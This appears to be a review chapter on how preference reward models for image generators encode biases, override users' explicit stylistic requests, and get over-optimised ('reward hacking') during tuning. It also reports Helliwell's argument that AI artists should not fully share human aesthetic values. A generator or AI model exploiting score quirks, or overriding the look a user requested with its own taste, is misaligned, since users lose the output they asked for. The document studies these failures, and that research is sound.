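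One experiment used prompts such as "full body photo of a Black male riding a bike", with 35 everyday objects and activities. It measured how sexualised the images became by the share that a classifier flagged as containing some sexual content, and by the share of the visible person that was bare skin below the face. Optimising for PickScore raised both measures more than optimising for any other score tested. The share of flagged images rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men, and bare skin increased 2.3 times as much for women as for men. Some women who were clothed before optimisation were unclothed after it, although there was nothing about nudity in the prompts.

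In another experiment, Abdel Magid and colleagues used prompts that named an occupation but not a race or gender. They first searched for starting noise that made the generator draw, for example, an Asian woman when the prompt asked for a doctor. Then they optimised the image and compared it with photographs of people who had stated their own race and gender, to see which group the person now resembled. They decided against measuring skin tone because the estimates depended too much on lighting.

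Of the images that did not show a White person at the start, 89% did after being optimised for a score from the HPS series. The figure was 76% for ImageReward and 36% for untuned CLIP. People who looked White at the start nearly always still did at the end. Optimising for ImageReward also turned more than 39% of the women into men, and optimising for CLIP turned more than 26%.

The unusual starting noise raises a doubt about these figures. If a generator draws mostly White doctors, an image of an Asian doctor found by a long search may be unstable, and almost any change could make the doctor look White. But when Abdel Magid and colleagues optimised for a lower score instead, people who did not look White at the start mostly kept their apparent race, so the effect depends on whether the score is raised or lowered.

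The figure for CLIP suggests that some of the movement towards White faces comes from the base model. It is harder to tell how much preference training added, because the method weights each score differently and may have optimized more strongly for HPS than for CLIP.

Scores for existing images show a similar pattern. Abdel Magid and colleagues scored sets of pictures that differ mainly in the race or gender of the person. HPS and ImageReward ranked pictures of White people highest on average, even with unflattering prompts such as "dishonest". Both seem to score a picture of a White person as a better picture whatever the prompt. If the scores reflected a good opinion of White people, one would expect the order to change when the prompt was an insult.

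For prompts that name an occupation, the difference in score between pictures of women and pictures of men followed American employment figures. Pictures of women tended to score higher for jobs that mostly women do, and pictures of men for jobs that mostly men do. A base model trained on captioned pictures would learn this pattern without any ratings. A user who types "a nurse" may have no preference about the nurse's gender, but the score still tends to be higher when the picture shows a woman.

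### Following a bias from the labels to the videos

*From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) traced gender preferences from raters' picks to reward models and then to generated videos. It began with pairs of images showing a man and a woman doing the same activity. In HPD v2, raters picked the man more often for 18 of 26 activities. In Pick-a-Pic, users picked the woman more often for 11 of 18. If each activity were a coin toss, a result at least this lopsided in the same direction would occur about 4% of the time for HPD v2 and 24% for Pick-a-Pic, so the evidence for Pick-a-Pic is weak.

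They also report that White people had the largest share of the preferred images, at 43% in HPD v2 and 40% in Pick-a-Pic. These shares alone are weak evidence of what the raters preferred, because the raters could pick only from what the generators had drawn. If most of the images showed White people, most of the preferred images would too.

Cai and colleagues had the generator FLUX make pictures of men and women doing 42 activities and scored the pictures against a prompt that did not mention gender. They also used the scores to tune a video generator and had three vision-language models classify the people in its videos. The models' labels correlated with human annotators' labels at 0.89 for gender and 0.73 for ethnicity.

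The middle column of the table gives the average score for men minus the average for women, in standard deviations. The last column converts the gender index in Cai and colleagues to percentages. Before tuning, about 90% of the videos showed men.

| Score | Men's score minus women's | Videos showing men after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no preference training | −0.07 | Not used for tuning |
| HPS v2.0 | +0.60 | 96% |
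| HPS v2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |
| Trained to favour men | +1.53 | 98% |
| Trained to favour women | −0.74 | 65% |

The last two rows come from an experiment that separates the effect of the labels from that of the base model. Cai and colleagues trained two reward models from CLIP on 2.94 million image pairs that differed in the person's gender, along with ordinary pairs from HPD v2. In the gender pairs, the labels always favored the man for one model and the woman for the other. The two models had the same base and saw the same images, but their scores favored opposite genders. Labels can therefore determine the direction of a bias, though real raters are never this one-sided.

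HPS v2.0 favours men far more than CLIP does, so this bias probably came from its training data. The update to HPS v2.1 reversed the bias, and that version slightly favours women. HPS v2.1 and PickScore both tend to favour women, which fits the changes that Mannering and colleagues saw in their portraits.

The size of a score's preference poorly predicted its effect on the videos. HPS v2.1 changed the share of men slightly more than the model trained to favour women did, although its measured preference was only about a seventh as large. The preference may differ between video frames and FLUX's pictures, or the score may reward something else that appears more often in videos of women. A test on still images can therefore miss much of a score's effect in tuning. A biased score can also make a generator's output more balanced if the generator started with the opposite bias, as this one did.

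Cai and colleagues found that scores differed little between ethnic groups, which disagrees with the results of Abdel Magid and colleagues. HPS v2.0 and v2.1 put White people slightly below an even share. The two teams scored different pictures with different prompts, so a demographic bias found with one set of images may not hold for another.

### Whose taste the LAION predictor learned

LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets, made the aesthetic predictor used to clean Stable Diffusion's training data. The predictor scores images from about 1 to 10. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) examined which images the predictor kept and how it was made.

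LAION used the predictor to select about 1.2 billion images with a score of at least 4.5, of which about 625,000 scored 6.5 or more. Captions that mention women were more common in the high-scoring group than expected by chance, and those that mention men or LGBTQ+ people were less common. The words "woman" and "women" appeared in the captions of 15,706 high-scoring images, "gay" or "gays" in 102 and "non-binary" in none. Images whose captions mention Christians, Hindus or Buddhists were also more likely to be in the high-scoring group than those whose captions mention Jews or Muslims. These counts do not show what caused the high scores. For example, pictures captioned with the word "woman" may more often be professional portraits.

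Taylor and colleagues then scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 reached 6.5, and 158 of these were oil paintings, watercolours or Japanese woodblock prints. None of the 177 came from the departments of Egyptian art, Islamic art, Greek and Roman art, or the arts of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. This may be partly because the predictor gives low scores to photographs of objects, which fill many of these departments.

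A collection of 81,444 images from the online encyclopedia WikiArt, mostly Western paintings, partly avoids that problem. The predictor gave 6.5 or higher to 208 of the 214 images by Édouard Cortès, a French painter of city scenes, but to one of the 762 by Picasso and none of the 479 by Dalí. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings scored that high.

The predictor learned from three collections of ratings:

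- 255,530 photographs from an English-language competition site, rated by its members between 2002 and 2012, with about 210 ratings each
- 146,372 generated images rated by 294 AI enthusiasts, the 50 most active of whom gave 87% of the ratings
- 26,730 images from the web, chosen to teach the predictor about text in pictures and rated by 18 volunteers

Most images in the last two collections had only one rating. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, built the predictor himself and gave the three collections equal weight because he liked the results best that way.

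The competition site's members rated each photograph for how well it suited a theme, and themes such as fear tended to get lower ratings. The predictor was trained on the average ratings without the themes, so it may have learned to score frightening pictures lower. It also favors realistic scenes, which is consistent with the large share of photographs in its training data. Nobody has retrained it on other people's ratings, so the match between its scores and its raters' preferences suggests a cause but does not establish one.

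In Mannering and colleagues' study of attractive faces, only CLIP works as a comparison model that was not trained on human preferences. The study also used the LAION predictor this way, but that predictor was trained on people's ratings of how much they liked an image.

### Bright pictures and dim ones

*Follow-Your-Preference* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that two of the scores, HPS v2 and PickScore, pull a generator in opposite directions. This should not happen if all the scores measure one human preference, even with different errors. The study used inpainting, in which a generator fills in a missing part of a picture. For each picture, the generator made 16 versions, a reward model scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring versions became a training pair. Generators trained on pairs scored by HPS v2 made bright, detailed pictures with vivid colours, while those trained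 on pairs scored by PickScore made dimmer, simpler pictures with muted colours.

Shen and colleagues judged this contrast by eye from sample outputs and did not measure brightness, but some of their numerical results support it. When they tuned an inpainting model called BrushNet on PickScore's choices, its average PickScore on one benchmark rose from 22.13 to 22.25 and its average HPS v2 score fell from 27.51 to 27.32. With a different model, FLUX.1 Fill, both scores rose, so the two do not always move in opposite directions.

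If two versions of a picture differ only in brightness, and HPS v2 ranks the bright one higher while PickScore ranks the dim one higher, at least one score is wrong about any given user. Both could still match their own raters' preferences, since the raters judged under different instructions. The effect of brightness on one or both scores may also come from the choice of images, as in the example of the hands. In any of these cases, a developer who tunes to "human preference" gets a different result depending on which score she uses.

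Which score works better for training also depends on the generator. BrushNet's pictures were already vivid. When the language model GPT-4 rated the results, training on choices made with PickScore raised BrushNet's rating from 79.4 to 82.7, while training on choices made with HPS v2 raised it only to 79.9. FLUX.1 Fill made plainer pictures, and training with HPS v2 worked slightly better for it, giving a rating of 84.7 against 84.2 with PickScore. One would expect this pattern if people liked moderate brightness best, because a score that always rewards more brightness would then improve a dull generator's pictures but make a vivid generator's worse.

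Shen and colleagues got good results with both generators by averaging the rankings of all nine reward models they tested. Averaging can cancel biases that point in opposite directions, such as those for bright and dim pictures, but not a bias that most of the scores share, such as the one towards attractive faces.

### Whether a score for attractive faces is biased or accurate

If people do prefer attractive faces, a score that rates them higher may be accurate rather than biased, depending on what "true" preference means.

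If "true" preference means actual choice, a reward model that predicts that a Pick-a-Pic user will click on the more attractive face is right whenever she does. But it can still exaggerate how strongly attractiveness affects choices. Suppose people pick the more attractive of two otherwise equal portraits 60% of the time. That portrait's Bradley–Terry score should then be about 0.4 higher than the other's. A lead of 1.5 would be an error, because it predicts that people pick it 82% of the time. To check for this, researchers would have to show the same matched pairs to people and to reward models. Mannering and colleagues found the same tendency in people and in scores, but they tested the two on different comparisons, so their results don't show whether it is equally strong in both.

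If a rater asked to judge fidelity ranks a photograph as better made because the sitter is handsome, she has made a mistake about the photograph. A score that predicts her ranking captures her answers accurately but is a biased measure of fidelity. The same is true of a leaderboard that presents people's votes as a ranking of image quality.

On the informed-preference reading, a rater truly prefers the attractive face if she would still choose it after understanding why she liked the picture. If she thought she was judging sharpness, she would probably want to correct her answer. But a rater choosing a portrait to look at might already know why she likes it and see nothing to correct. A score that rewards attractiveness would be accurate for her, and adjusting it to ignore attractiveness would make it less accurate.

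Whether a score should rise for an attractive face depends on what the image is for. An attractive face may help a perfume advertisement, so a higher score would be accurate there. But suppose the designer of the anti-litter campaign asks for a photograph of local volunteers picking up rubbish. If they all look like models, people may take the poster for an advertisement and ignore it, so the same increase in score would be a bias.

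Hume's true judges would distinguish a beautiful sitter from a good portrait, since they notice how a picture is made and have freed themselves from prejudice. Many admired portraits show old or plain people. By Hume's standard of taste, generally favouring attractive faces is therefore a bias, except where the sitter's beauty serves the work. Choosing experienced raters may not be enough to remove this bias. Many of the people who gave the LAION predictor's ratings were practised photographers, and people who have practised in one tradition can keep its prejudices.

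If raters construct their preferences when asked, the two instructions in the user study may have produced two different preferences, neither of them closer to a preference the raters already had. In that case, no general fact determines how much a score should reward attractiveness, and a developer has to decide which question she wants answered. The mistake about fidelity is still a mistake, because how well an image is made does not depend on how anyone asks about it.

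All these answers concern the person who wants the image. Race and gender raise a further problem because the people the images represent also have a stake in them. Suppose every user who typed "a doctor" picked the White doctor. A score that predicted this would be accurate on the first reading, but a Black doctor could still object that a generator treats her group unfairly if it almost never draws anyone like her. Better predictions of what users prefer would not answer that objection.

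## When a request goes against general taste

A designer who asks for a drab, badly lit underpass knows why she wants it to look that way. Anyone else who sees her prompt and two images has to guess her reason, and may pick the better-looking image. A reward model also lacks this information, because its only inputs are the prompt and the image.

### Guessing what a stranger wanted

Kirstain and colleagues measured how hard this guessing is by showing people pairs of images from Pick-a-Pic's test set and checking how often they picked the same image as the user who had written the prompt. People matched the user's choice 68.0% of the time and PickScore matched it 70.5% of the time, so Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore "superhuman".

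It also calls the people experts, but they were the researchers' friends and colleagues and did not know what the user had in mind. Kirstain and colleagues acknowledge this and say that "superhuman" here means better than a person who lacks the user's context, idea and motivation. It doesn't mean that PickScore predicts what users want better than the users do, or that it rates pictures better than people do.

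Even the narrower claim rests on a small margin. The test set has 500 pairs, so 2.5 percentage points amount to about a dozen pairs. PickScore also had an advantage with ties, because the researchers used separate pairs to set how close two scores should be for it to predict a tie, but made no similar adjustment to people's use of ties. PickScore was also trained on 583,747 examples from the same app, which gave it far more training in this task than the people had.

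An average can also hide poor results on unusual requests. Suppose a tenth of prompts ask for something that most people would find unattractive. A scoring model that judges 75% of the ordinary prompts and 30% of the unusual ones correctly would be 70.5% accurate overall. A person who judges 69% and 60% correctly would be only about 68% accurate overall, but would serve the designer much better. Kirstain and colleagues did not report accuracy separately for such prompts. They noticed that PickScore often favoured more attractive images than untuned CLIP did, sometimes even when those images were less faithful to the prompt.

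### Asking generators for unattractive pictures

To test unusual requests, Guo and colleagues had a language model rewrite 300 captions of everyday photographs, adding to each a request for two to four traits that raters are normally told to mark down, such as poor lighting or missing detail. One rewritten prompt describes a dimly lit street with a barely visible red bus, in faded colours that suggest loneliness. Ten generators then made one image from each original caption and one from each rewritten prompt.

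The language model that wrote the prompts also judged which of the two images fitted the rewritten prompt better. Its judgments agreed closely with people's (weighted kappa of 0.80). DanceFlux, a version of FLUX.1-dev tuned mainly on HPS v2.1 and CLIP, did worst. For about 64% of the prompts, its image from the rewritten prompt fitted that prompt no better than its ordinary image did.

The table shows average HPSv3 scores for seven of the generators. Guo and colleagues scored both images against the original caption, so a large drop means the generator moved far from conventional beauty when asked to.

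| Generator | Tuning | Image from original caption | Image from rewritten prompt | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | Starting point for the next two | 12.2 | 9.1 | 3.2 |
| DanceFlux | HPS v2.1 and CLIP | 13.9 | 12.8 | 1.1 |
| PrefFlux | Following complex prompts | 13.0 | 10.2 | 2.8 |
| FLUX.1 Krea | Krea's own taste, from a rawer version of FLUX | 12.1 | 7.7 | 4.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Starting point for the next one | 11.7 | 6.5 | 5.2 |
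| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, tuned | PickScore | 13.5 | 10.7 | 2.8 |
| Nano Banana (Google) | Not public | 12.1 | 2.7 | 9.4 |

After tuning on a preference score, both starting generators produced images that stayed more polished when the prompt asked for less polish. But the language model did not clearly judge the version tuned on PickScore to fail more often than the original. Its images still changed in the direction the prompt asked for, but less than the original's did.

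Nano Banana's ordinary images scored about as high as FLUX.1-dev's, but its images for the rewritten prompts scored far lower. So a generator that makes attractive pictures by default can still make unattractive ones on request.

The prompts are the weakest part of this experiment. A person who wants a grim picture usually has a reason and describes a look that fits it. The language model combined traits at random, and some of its prompts include combinations of faults that few people would ask for. One describes a table setting that is blurry, noisy, broken and warped. The results show that some generators fail to follow such requests, but not how often real users have this problem. Prompts collected from illustrators or photographers would be a better test.

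### When the score favours the wrong image

Guo and colleagues then gave reward models the rewritten prompt and both images, and checked which image scored higher. They left out pairs that the language model had labeled a tie.

| Model | Agreed with the language model's verdict |
|---|---|
| BLIP, no preference training | 96.5% |
| CLIP, no preference training | 91.3% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
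| MPS | 70.6% |
| HPS v2.1 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

HPSv3 did worse than chance. The paper's other figures imply that the language model chose the conventional image in at most about a tenth of the pairs, so HPSv3 must have scored the conventional image above the one that fitted the prompt in more than half of the pairs. For the street with the barely visible bus, it gave the conventional image 14.56 and the fitting one 11.89. Under the plain Bradley–Terry formula, those scores predict that people would prefer the conventional image about 94% of the time.

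BLIP and CLIP usually identified the right image. Guo and colleagues therefore conclude that the prompts were not too complex and that preference training caused the failures. The comparison is most direct for ImageReward, which started from BLIP and did 20 points worse, and less exact for PickScore, which started from a larger version of CLIP than the one they tested.

PickScore's lead over HPSv3 may come from its raters. Pick-a-Pic users judged images for their own prompts, so a user who asked for a gloomy street could choose the gloomy image. Many of HPSv3's labels came from people who judged strangers' prompts. The two models also differ in their base models and training images, so this explanation needs a separate test. Still, HPSv3 is newer and predicts ordinary choices better, so its weaker result here shows that progress on ordinary choices need not carry over to unusual requests.

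In a more controlled test, Guo and colleagues generated a happy face and edited it to look angry, afraid or sad, trying to keep everything else the same. When the prompt described the negative emotion, HPSv3 scored the matching face higher in only 19% of cases for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. BLIP did so in 96%, 79% and 95%. The image generator DanceFlux usually followed prompts for happy faces but often drew neutral or even cheerful ones when prompted for anger, fear or sadness.

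### Photographs, paintings and *The Scream*

Because generated images of blur and gloom might just be bad images, Guo and colleagues collected 2,928 real photographs with deliberate grain, blur, extreme exposure and similar effects. A language model wrote two captions for each photograph, one that included the effect and one that left it out. A generator made a clean image from the second caption, and HPSv3 scored both the photograph and the clean image against the first caption. On average, the clean image scored 5.9 points higher than the photograph, on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 15. For effects that imitate worn or damaged film, the gap was 13.2 points.

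In these pairs, one picture is a photograph and the other is generated, so the effect is not the only difference. To find out how much the effect matters, researchers could repeat the test with ordinary, sharp photographs from the same collection. If HPSv3 also scored those several points below generated images, part of the gap would come from something other than grain or blur.

The test on paintings gave a more striking result but is weaker evidence. HPSv3 gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* a score of 5.23, while polished generated images typically score between 10 and 15. About 10,000 paintings averaged 5.86, which would have ranked them tenth of twelve on HPSv3's leaderboard of generators in August 2025. BLIP matched the paintings to their captions almost perfectly, so bad captions don't explain the low scores.

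However, HPSv3 was trained mostly on pairs of images that share a prompt, so a painting's score of 5.23 for one caption is hard to compare with a generated image's score of 12 for another. Fame also differs from preference, since many people who admire *The Scream* might pick a prettier picture for their wall. A fairer test would generate an image from the painting's caption, then compare people's choices between that image and the painting with HPSv3's scores for the two.

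### Whether a default taste is a fault

HPSv3's developers could object that they built it to model general preference, so it is unfair to test it on requests for pictures most people dislike. Guo and colleagues largely accept that this is the model's purpose. They say that the results are not a technical failure and that the models are doing what they were trained to do. They criticize the training objective, because a model that gets better at finding what most people like becomes worse for someone who wants something else.

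How serious this is depends on how developers use the score. Using it to summarize average taste does the designer no harm. But if developers tune a generator on it, as DanceFlux's developers did with HPS v2.1, the generator may give her a handsome underpass when she asked for a drab one. On the purpose reading of true preference, the handsome underpass is a worse image no matter how many people like it.

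General taste is more useful when the prompt doesn't specify how the image should look. Someone who types "a bus on a street" probably wants a clear, pleasant picture, so a murky one would usually be wrong. Guo and colleagues agree that a generator may follow general preferences by default, as long as it follows explicit requests to depart from them. The disagreement is therefore about prompts that do specify how the image should look. The usual argument for a default doesn't apply to these prompts, because the generator doesn't have to guess.

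Nano Banana's results are evidence against the objection that serving unusual requests would make ordinary images worse. If such requests are rare, developers could justify spending less effort on them, but rarity would not make an attractive image the right response.

### Helliwell's argument against full alignment

Guo and colleagues want a generator to follow the user even when most people would dislike the result. Helliwell (2024), in *Aesthetic Value and the AI Alignment Problem*, goes further and argues that people should not want AI systems to share all their aesthetic values. She has in mind future systems that make art on their own initiative. A version in her doctoral thesis, Helliwell (2022), in *Art-ificial*, can be written out as follows:

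1. The demand that AI systems share human values covers aesthetic values as well as moral ones.
2. An AI artist's aesthetic values could differ from people's.
3. What people like at a given time is an unreliable guide to which art has lasting value.
4. An AI artist that always followed people's current preferences would give up work they disliked at first, including work they would later have come to value.
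5. Therefore, people should not want an AI artist to align fully with their aesthetic preferences.

For the first premise, Helliwell points to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who proposed that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, which he did not limit to moral ones. One objection is that people worry about alignment because a powerful machine could kill them, while a machine with odd taste in painting is no threat. Helliwell grants that the stakes are lower, but she thinks it would be hard to build a system that treats moral and aesthetic value separately, since a work of art can be cruel or offensive. In any case, developers of image generators already try to align them with taste.

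Her evidence for the second premise comes from image recognition. In a 2018 study, a system shown the outline of a cat filled with elephant-skin texture labelled it an elephant, whereas people would call it a cat. If machines weigh texture more heavily than shape, Helliwell suggests, they may also find different things beautiful. But mislabelling an image doesn't show a difference in taste, and tuning a generator on people's picks continually pushes it towards their taste. On the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *The Art of Misalignment*, Helliwell accepts that today's systems probably experience nothing, but replies that they could still make something of aesthetic value to people, and that lacking experience might make them more likely to diverge from human taste.

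The third premise rests on cases such as Van Gogh, who had little success in his lifetime, and Picasso's *Les Demoiselles d'Avignon*, which baffled even his friends. But people remember the rejected works that later became famous and forget the far larger number that stayed rejected, so early dislike is not a sign of hidden value. Repeated exposure may also explain some of the later admiration, as Cutting's experiment with Impressionist paintings suggests. Helliwell needs something like Hume's standard of taste to call the later verdict more accurate and not just different, and she does appeal to his idea that great art survives changes of fashion.

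One possible objection to the fourth premise is that a well-designed system would not stop offering unfamiliar work so quickly. Russell's machine starts out uncertain about what people want, so it might keep offering such work to find out. Many people also like to be challenged, and a system that learned this would have a reason to challenge them. The podcast hosts suggested that innovative art might appeal to values people already have without knowing it. Helliwell answered that a system which learns from behaviour could not detect values that people do not yet show.

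If the premises hold, they rule out only full alignment. Helliwell supports what the philosopher Martin Peterson calls the moderate view, that AI systems should share some but not all human values. She illustrates why some limits have to stay with the example of restaurants that serve food in the dark to heighten the other senses. An AI system inspired by them might permanently damage people's sight to give them a richer experience.

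The argument supports the designer less than it may seem to. Guo and colleagues cite Helliwell in support, and they all reject current average taste as the only guide. But an independent AI artist that ignored the designer's request to pursue a look that critics might admire in fifty years would not give her the poster she asked for. Helliwell says on the podcast that she might well want a tool like the image generator DALL·E to match her own taste when she uses it.

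### Scoring the request and the appeal separately

To serve the designer, a developer needs to know whether an image scores well because it follows the prompt or because people generally like how it looks. A single score mixes the two, and *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) points out that a generator can then raise its score by adjusting brightness, contrast or saturation while ignoring the prompt.

The obvious remedy is to compute two scores. *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (2025) uses one score for how fully an image contains what the text describes, and another, based on the image alone, for how much people would like it. The paper reports that this method is over 10% more accurate than existing ones at predicting preferences. But because the second score ignores the prompt, it doesn't account for the designer's request for poor lighting and will always favour the more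 attractive underpass. Separating the scores helps her only if the developer also changes how much each one counts.

Suppose the drab image gets 0.9 for following the prompt and 0.2 for appeal, and the handsome one gets 0.5 and 0.8. If the developer adds the scores, the handsome image wins by 1.3 to 1.1. If she first discards every image that scores below 0.8 for following the prompt and then picks the most appealing of the rest, the drab image wins.

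*AutoRubric-T2I* replaces the single score with written rules, each with its own weight. A developer can read a rule that rewards good lighting and switch it off when a prompt asks for darkness, which she cannot do with PickScore. But the weights come from people's preferences, so unless she switches that rule off, it would favour good lighting for everyone.

Ban and colleagues have the most extensive results from training a generator on separate scores. Alongside their preference score, they use a score for following the prompt. To compute it, they had a language model turn each of 10,000 prompts into a checklist of about 18 yes-or-no questions. A second model looks at each generated image and answers the questions, and the score is the share it answers with yes.

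A generator can satisfy such a checklist by adding things that weren't requested. Given a prompt for children's toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, a generator trained on the checklist and the preference score put a solid wooden horse on the table. Ban and colleagues therefore added a second checklist that penalises such additions. They apply it only to prompts that a language model classifies as strict, since someone who asks for a country road in an Impressionist style may be happy to see flowers beside it.

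The table shows how often a language model chose the tuned FLUX.2-dev over the original, where 50% means no improvement. The two columns use different preference scores.

| Scores used in training | With the score trained on Arena votes | With PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% | 46.1% |
| First checklist only | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| Preference and first checklist | 58.9% | 57.7% |
| Both checklists, second one on all prompts | 60.5% | 52.0% |
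| Both checklists, second one on strict prompts only | 64.2% | 58.1% |

The preference score and the first checklist improved the generator only when used together. Training on the checklist alone washed out detail and sometimes lost the style the prompt asked for. A second language model also preferred the full combination to the preference score alone. But each figure comes from a single training run, and Ban and colleagues picked the best of five saved versions with the same language model that produced these results. Arena's voters judged only generators trained on a combination of scores, so their votes confirm that the combination works but don't show how much each part contributes.

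Ban and colleagues also found a failure close to the designer's problem. Their tuned generator sometimes produced a polished photograph when the prompt called for an illustration, as it did with a prompt for the style of the children's illustrator Elsa Beskow. In response, they gave an image no credit for its preference score if a detector found that it had drifted towards photography contrary to the prompt.

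The veto lets a request override general appeal only for the two faults the detectors can detect, this drift and garbled text. When a prompt specifies bad lighting, the preference score still counts in full, so a generator could satisfy the checklist with a slightly dim underpass and score higher by making it attractive. Ban and colleagues did not report results for deliberately unattractive images. Running their generator on Guo and colleagues' 300 prompts would show whether the checklists are enough or whether the developer must also stop rewarding appeal in the qualities the prompt specifies.

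## Whether a higher score means better images

Many people would at least like a picture that turns a drab underpass golden, but developers can also tune a generator until it gets high scores for pictures that appeal to almost no one. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, now usually stated as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart warned in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it to control something.

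*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four forms of the law. In the regressional form, a high score reflects partly quality and partly lucky error, so selecting for high scores also selects for lucky errors. In the extremal form, the score matches people's judgment of ordinary images but not of unusual ones. In the causal form, the score rewards features that accompany good images without making them good. For example, if the better generators in a dataset also used stronger colours, a reward model may learn to score strong colours highly, and strengthening the colours will then raise the score without improving the image.

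The adversarial form requires someone who exploits the measure on purpose, such as a company that tunes a generator to climb a leaderboard. The other three can occur even when everyone involved wants better images.

### Choosing the best of 16 images

The regressional form is the mildest. Suppose a developer generates 16 images for a prompt and shows the one with the highest score. The scores and people's judgments are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, and we measure both in standard deviations from the average image. The highest of 16 scores is then about 1.77 on average. An image's expected human judgment is the correlation times its score, so

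expected gain in human judgment = 0.5 × 1.77 ≈ 0.88

The score makes the improvement look twice as large as it is, but the user would still prefer the chosen image to a random one about 74% of the time. Selecting from more images continues to help. The highest-scoring of 1,000 images would gain about 3.24 in score and 1.62 in human judgment.

The result changes if the score's largest errors occur among the highest-scoring images. Suppose one image in 100 is garish, and garishness raises an image's score by 3 but lowers people's judgment of it by 2. Over all images, the correlation between score and judgment falls only from 0.5 to about 0.41, so a developer who checked the score on ordinary images might not worry. The table shows what happens when she selects the top-scoring image.

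| Images to choose from | Score of the chosen image | Human judgment of it | Human judgment if no image were garish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 64 | 2.8 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 4.5 | −1.1 | 1.6 |

A set of 16 images usually contains no garish one, but a set of 1,000 contains about ten, and one of those nearly always has the highest score. The developer then shows the user an image that is worse than one picked at random. Fine-tuning can cause the same problem more quickly because it makes high-scoring kinds of image more common.

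### The over-optimisation curve

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this pattern for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting human judgments at every stage would have cost too much, so they used one large reward model in place of human raters and called its scores "gold". They trained smaller reward models on its preference labels, optimised answers for the smaller models' scores, and measured how the gold score changed.

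The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the score they were optimising kept rising. For best-of-n selection, the gold score followed

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, α measures how fast the gold score improves at first, and β measures how fast the improvement wears off. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the formula has log d instead of d inside the brackets. The gold score generally peaked higher with larger reward models trained on more data.

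These experiments are old and involved text. No human raters judged the final outputs, so the experiments show only how one model's score diverges from another's. Nobody seems to have fitted a similar curve to human judgments of images, but several studies have found that images got worse while scores rose.

### What over-optimised images look like

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tuned FLUX.1-dev on HPS v2. The score rose throughout, but from about step 160 the images became severely oversaturated. When they tuned the same generator on UnifiedReward, a reward model built on a vision-language model, its images gradually became unnaturally dark. The different results suggest that tuning moved the generator towards a quirk of whichever score was used.

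The tuning method may have made this worse. It makes eight images for each prompt, scores them and calculates how strongly to encourage or discourage each one:

advantage = (score − group's average score) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Three images that score 0.280, 0.281 and 0.282 get the same advantages (about −1.22, 0 and 1.22) as three that score 0.20, 0.28 and 0.36. The generator therefore learns as much from a trivial difference, which may be pure error, as from a large one. Wang and colleagues call this an "illusory advantage".

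Their remedy replaces the scores with win rates. A model compares every pair of images in the group, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. They also tried turning UnifiedReward's own scores into win rates, which changed only how the method used the scores, not the reward model. The images then darkened much less.

That test is good evidence that win rates help, but the explanation is incomplete. The method also divides win rates by their standard deviation, so a group of nearly identical images still produces full-sized corrections. Win rates limit the effect of a single extreme score. If one of eight images scores far above seven that are almost equal, its advantage is about 2.65 with raw scores and 1.53 with win rates. This limit may matter more than the handling of small differences, since an image that exploits an error in the score is likely to be an outlier.

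Newer reward models still have this problem. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, trained a reward model on about 800,000 comparisons from HPDv3 and used it to tune Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. By step 780, the generator sometimes added people who were not in the prompt. It also drifted towards anime and illustration when the prompt did not specify a realistic picture. Liu and colleagues noticed that the reward model tended to score images with people higher, which would explain the added people.

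Each of these images could look fine to someone who had not read the prompt. A person standing in the street is a fault only if the user wanted the street empty. Oversaturation is easier to notice, and so are the defects that Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, found in every version they tuned. In this field, "reward hacking" usually means raising a score without improving what it should measure.

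### Defects that several reward models miss

Hong and colleagues tuned four versions of the generator Janus-Pro, each on one of these scores: HPS v2, an object detector that checks whether the requested things appear, a model that judges whether the image matches the prompt, and a combination of HPS v2 and the detector. HPS v2 led to vivid, oversaturated pictures, while the detector and the matching model led to simple scenes with a few central objects. All four versions produced broken structures, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

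To test whether reward models notice such defects, the researchers collected 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair had the same prompt, and people had identified one as defective and the other as free of defects.

| Reward model | Sound image scored higher | Tie | Defective image scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 |
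| Matching model | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| HPS v2 | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 |

If a tie counts as half right, ImageReward had the highest accuracy, at 68%, while HPS v2 was close to chance, at 53%. Two other models, which rate technical image quality, had accuracies of 51% and 39%.

The table shows two different weaknesses. The object detector usually gave both images the same score, so tuning on it would neither directly encourage a third arm nor discourage one. The LAION predictor scored the defective image higher more often than chance would easily explain, so tuning on it could make defects more common. However, the images in a pair also differed in other ways, and if the defective ones had richer colours or better lighting, the predictor may have been responding to those.

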